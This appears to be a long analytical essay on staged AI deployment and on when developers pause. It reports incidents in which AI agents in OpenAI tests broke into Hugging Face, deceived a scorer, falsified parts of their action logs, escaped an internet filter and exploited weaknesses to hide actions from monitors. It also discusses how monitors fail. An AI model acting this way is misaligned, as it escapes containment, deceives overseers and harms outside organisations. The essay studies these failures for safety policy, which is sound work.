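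When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the number of flags would also halve if both models misbehaved equally often and the monitors caught 80 percent of the misbehaviour in Sol and only 40 percent in Astra. Tests that record what a model does, like the one Astra passed after the July attack, are less vulnerable to this problem than tests that depend on reading its reasoning.

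OpenAI could explain the attack largely because the models involved wrote openly about what they were doing, including their attempts to deceive the scorer. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but that estimate applies to the July models. A successor with the same aims and Astra's control over its reasoning might not have left such clear evidence.

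METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own and did not check that claim.

### Failures inside the laboratory

The main model in the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. Sol also took part. OpenAI had released it to the public on 9 July, two days before the break-in, but the copies in the attack were running in OpenAI's own tests, so offering Sol to fewer customers would have made no difference.

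Similar failures have occurred at other companies and in other months. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the first in April, according to Anadolu Agency. On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions, the Press Trust of India reported. All of these failures happened before a release or separately from one.

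The danger of this kind of failure may be greater in the laboratory than after release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the full abilities of its models. In preliminary experiments after the attack, the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product cut the models' tendency to attack forbidden systems to less than 1 percent of its level in the research setting. A plan that limits exposure by holding a model back from customers can therefore fail to cover the period when the model has the fewest restraints.

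Companies can also stage exposure internally by limiting how many agents run at once and what they can reach. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. A much smaller first run would have limited the damage, but it might not have revealed the danger, because an agent that looks for others to cooperate with seems harmless when there are no others.

The published cases don't show that most AI failures happen in laboratories, because they include only failures that companies discovered and chose to disclose. Companies can search their own records more easily than their customers', so fraud or bad medical advice after a release may never appear in a technical report.

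### Two readings of the same record

Someone who favours staging can point out that all of this fell well short of catastrophe. The agents broke into Hugging Face and downloaded private code, but people regained control and nobody died. OpenAI also learned from the attack which training tasks encourage cheating and what kind of monitoring would have caught it. Its next major model did better in tests modelled on the failure. In the earlier formula for the critical step, *c* is the share of the danger that already shows up in weaker systems. It looks high here because most parts of the attack had appeared two months earlier.

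A sceptic can answer that five warnings in nine weeks did not prevent the sixth and largest event. In early July, OpenAI's staff blocked the routes that agents had used, and within three days agents had found others. This suggests that the agents still tended to look for ways out. An agent escaped an internet filter in September, even after much larger repairs. Nor did each new model reliably stay within limits better than the last. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra that month because, among other things, it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

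Each reading fits some of these facts poorly. The September escape was far smaller than the July attack, as one would expect if repairs were working. OpenAI also found the weakness in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, as testing is meant to do. But the improvement in Astra came with a decline in the main method for checking it.

The two sides disagree about whether the repairs fixed the underlying cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of future incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the planned remedy would address the root cause. A developer could also test the remedy directly by training two copies of a model, one with the new safeguards in training and one without, and giving both impossible tasks in settings that nobody has used or repaired before. If the repaired copy cheats less there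 too, the training has carried over to new settings. An improvement limited to settings like the July tests would mean that the model had learned to avoid only one mistake.

It would also help if developers wrote down, before training a model, which abilities and failures they expect and at what rate. Without such forecasts, almost any failure can look in hindsight as if someone had been warned of it. ARC Prize's forecast about efficiency was mistaken, but it was useful because it was specific enough to be proved wrong.

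Time will provide some evidence of whether the repairs fixed the cause, but slowly. Suppose the chance of another attack at least as serious as July's is 20 percent per quarter if they did and 60 percent if they did not. An observer who considers both possibilities equally likely and then sees such an attack should put the probability that the repairs failed to fix the cause at 75 percent. Three more quarters without another such attack would lower it to 27 percent. Leading companies release several new models in that time, and each may need different repairs.

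This calculation assumes that an attack would be discovered. Developers can test part of that assumption by planting known misbehaviour in a model's records and measuring how much of it the monitors catch. They would have to repeat the test for every new model, because Astra's monitors became less reliable within one generation.

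## Whether a staged process stops when it should

Even a monitor that catches every failure makes a transition safer only if someone stops, or at least waits, when it detects one. The case for staging depends on someone doing so, and there are good reasons to doubt that they will.

### The value of an option that people may not use

In the earlier four-step example, an even chance of a warning before each later fatal step lowered the total risk from 20 to 12.7 percent, because the society always stopped when it got one. Suppose it stops after a warning only with probability *q*. The total risk is then

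R₀ − q · w · (R₀ − p₁)

where R₀ is the risk of the single leap, *w* is the chance of a warning before a fatal step, and p₁ is the 5.43 percent risk of the first step, which comes without warning.

| Chance of stopping after a warning | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12.7% |
| 75% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 16.4% |
| 25% | 18.2% |
| 0% | 20% |

The gain from staging is proportional to *q*, the fraction of warnings the society heeds, but the drawbacks are not. If every step also carries a 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake, four steps are safer than a single crossing only when the society heeds more than about a third of its warnings.

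If most of the danger lies in the last step, the last decision matters most. Suppose the whole 20 percent risk falls on that step, again with an even chance of a warning. A society with a 90 percent chance of stopping after a warning faces a total risk of 11 percent, and one with a 30 percent chance faces 17 percent. People may be least willing to stop when the full benefit is one step away.

For a warning to have any effect, someone has to recognise it, decide to act on it and get others to obey. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, *q* is only 51 percent.

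### Why a planner may change its mind

A planner can abandon a cautious plan without being careless or greedy. *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (Martimort and Guillouet, 2020) studies a planner whose actions add up, as carbon emissions do. A catastrophe is always possible, and it becomes permanently more likely once the total passes a tipping point. If the planner knows where the tipping point lies, or would notice passing it, the plan that looks best at the start still looks best later. If the planner can't tell whether it has passed the tipping point, it later wants to go faster than planned.

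The future seems less worth protecting once the damage may already be done. Suppose the yearly rate of catastrophe is 1 percent before the tipping point and 10 percent after it. A planner who is 95 percent sure that the tipping point is still ahead, and expects to stay below it, has an 88 percent chance of surviving the next ten years. If the planner is only 50 percent sure, the chance falls to 64 percent, so giving something up today for the sake of year ten looks less worthwhile.

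Martimort and Guillouet suggest capping actions at a level that nobody can change for a fixed period. One of their examples is Switzerland's 2017 vote to ban genetically modified crops for four years. The cap helps when the tipping point is unlikely to come early, because a planner without a cap would then start too fast. The drawback is that the planner can't adjust the cap in response to what they learn during that period.

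*Acting in the Darkness*, a later version of the same work, does not include this argument for a cap. There Guillouet and Martimort let the planner track both the total so far and the probability that the tipping point has already been passed. If later decision-makers can see what earlier ones did, they follow the best plan without a cap. If they can't, they are too optimistic that the tipping point is still ahead and act too cautiously, though simulations suggest that the resulting loss is small. The problem in the 2020 version therefore seems to arise because the planner reconsiders the plan knowing only the total. Good records of how a society reached its present level might provide much of the benefit of a cap.

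Money already spent is another obstacle to stopping. Suppose a project costs $4 billion, paid in four equal parts, and bad news after the third payment lowers its expected benefit to $1.5 billion. Nobody would have started the project for that benefit, but it still makes sense to finish, because finishing costs only $1 billion more. If the news lowers the benefit to $0.8 billion, the planner should stop, but many people would want to finish to justify the $3 billion already spent. In 1985 the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether a company should spend its last million dollars of research money on a plane that radar can't detect, when a rival was already selling a better one. When the project was 90 percent complete, 85 percent said yes, compared with 17 percent when the company had not started it.

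Competition weakens the case for stopping even for a planner who ignores past spending. If a rival is three months behind and would disregard the same warning, a leader who stops for good delays the disaster by only three months and gives up whatever influence it had over how the rival proceeds.

### Getting used to damage

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how an organisation can stop seeing warnings as warnings. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Each joint had two rubber O-ring seals. The design did not allow for any damage to them, but engineers kept finding it in boosters recovered from earlier flights.

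| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded one main O-ring | Kept flying |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted it, because calculations showed the rings would still seal |
| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Gas had blown past the main ring in two joints | Accepted the risk |
| April 1985 | Gas had burned through a main ring and eroded the backup | Made the fault a formal bar to launching, then waived the bar for six flights in a row |

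Vaughan concluded that the people involved had mostly followed their own rules. Each time, they analysed the damage, found a reason the joint would hold, and from then on treated that much damage as normal. She called this the "normalization of deviance".

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, gave an example of this reasoning. On one flight, gas eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong.

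The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching with the rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the ring temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The engineers could not prove that the launch would fail, and by then the organisation expected such proof from anyone who wanted to stop.

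In the models of a hidden threshold, a safe step gives no sign of how near the danger is. Warning signs did appear in the O-rings, but each safe return made the next sign easier to dismiss. *q* can therefore fall during a transition as people ignore warnings and survive.

This story looks simpler in hindsight than it was, because NASA tolerated many other faults that never destroyed a shuttle, and stopping for all of them would have ended the programme. But in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after years of accepting damage from insulating foam that broke off during launch.

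Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff similarly kept the tests running after earlier escapes. But OpenAI seems to have missed some of the warnings altogether, so its staff could not have grown used to them. Better monitoring helps catch such warnings, but it would not have helped NASA, which had already seen the damage to its rings.

### A promise to pause, and the pauses that followed

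In 2023 Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The promise was in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

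Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that governments had acted slowly and that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. Anthropic had also struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory study was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

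Competition was also part of the reason. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that making commitments alone made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety promises worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. That is a fair defence against the charge of bad faith, but it also means the pledge was never likely to hold when it was hardest to keep.

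In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until it matches their precautions. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, where Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

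Even so, the companies paused in 2026. Anthropic described its partial pause on 31 August in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Company and time in 2026 | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
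| Anthropic, August | Cyber evaluations by outsiders, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good; it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

During the August pause, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and expanded its monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI kept the largest run on hold to gather more evidence that its safeguards worked and its models were aligned. The run restarted on 28 August, but OpenAI paused again after the escape of 20 September.

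This time OpenAI set teams of AI agents to escape from its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This explanation covers how well OpenAI can contain its models but doesn't address whether they have stopped trying to escape.

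OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier AI training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

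These pauses show that companies will stop for days or weeks to repair a known fault, at considerable cost and while rivals keep working. They are weak evidence that a company would stop for years or for a problem with no known repair. OpenAI's pauses also came after an attack on another company became public, whereas warnings during a hold are more likely to be small and private.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of willingness to stop. OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product largely because of its own test results. But the model's replacement soon crossed a new capability threshold, so cancelling one release did not stop the rise in capability.

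### Making a stop more likely

A company can decide in advance what will make it stop. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. On 7 August 2026, sixteen months after publishing these rules, OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and much of the work on Astra stayed paused until the research environments met a higher standard. The rules only partly explain these measures, because the attack on Hugging Face had given OpenAI other reasons to take them.

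Anthropic says its own policy led it to build better filters against biological weapons, and in May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards without being sure that its models required them. A rule may therefore work well when a company can comply without giving up much. But a company that would have to give up a lot has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed the threshold, a problem Williams and Freund also discuss.

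Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the changes to Anthropic's policy reflect learning or normalization. Version 2.0 doubled the time between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced staff to test frequently at the expense of quality. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one security standard had to cover, in the same month that Anthropic activated that standard. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, but NASA had reasons too, and it is hard to judge how good such reasons are without the evidence behind them.

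OpenAI's new alarm rule avoids some of this by changing the burden of proof. When monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The engineers at Thiokol faced the opposite burden. But false alarms can wear people down. If one alarm in a hundred is real and staff can clear nine in ten of the false ones in time, a thousand alarms will produce 10 justified pauses and 99 needless ones, and managers will want to loosen the rule.

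Outside evaluators can recognise a problem that a company has missed or explained away, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, they see a nearly complete report, and they publish their criticisms, but they have no veto. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, while OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. An outside review on that schedule can affect a restart only if the company agrees to wait for it.

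Legal powers can make a stop binding on a company that disagrees. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers that refuse, up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers are too new to have much of a record. They apply mainly to models on the European market, since the Act exempts most research and testing before a model's release. The Commission can therefore limit people's exposure to a model more easily than it can stop a laboratory from building a more capable one.

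Governments can delay a release, as the American government did when it held back Claude Fable for weeks. A government with legal power can also stop rivals at the same time, which changes the competitive problem. But it can stop only companies within its reach, and only if officials are willing to use that power against companies they may regard as national assets.

### Stopping the wrong thing

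A rule written early may respond to the wrong danger. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not justify those safeguards. Martimort and Guillouet mention Austria's 1978 ban on nuclear power, which arguably came before greenhouse gases were a strong concern there. A rule can also miss a new danger. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat programs, and few people would have thought to write a rule about hundreds of agents cooperating to leave a test.

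Anthropic now prefers to require a strong argument for safety, and calls a fixed list of controls "overly rigid". Requiring an argument adapts better to new evidence, but it returns the decision to people who may be under pressure to continue. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge.

Whether a crude rule is better than a company's own judgment depends on how much harm failing to stop would do. Suppose stopping is right in one case out of ten, and a needless stop does 5 units of harm. The crude rule stops in 90 percent of the cases where it should and 40 percent of the cases where it should not. The company, using its own judgment, stops in 30 percent of the cases where it should and 5 percent of the cases where it should not.

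| Cost of failing to stop | Average cost with the rule | Average cost with judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 7.2 |

The rule is better than judgment when a missed stop does more than about five times as much harm as a needless one. That favours using judgment for faults a company can repair after release and rules for irreversible harm.

An expiry date limits the harm a bad rule can do. Martimort and Guillouet's cap lasts for a limited time, and in their model it should end when the planner would choose the capped level even without it. A developer could promise that every new model will wait 60 days between its final tests and its wide release, however good the results look. If the wait proves needless, the developer loses 60 days, and because the promise was made in advance, nobody has to argue for the wait just before a launch.
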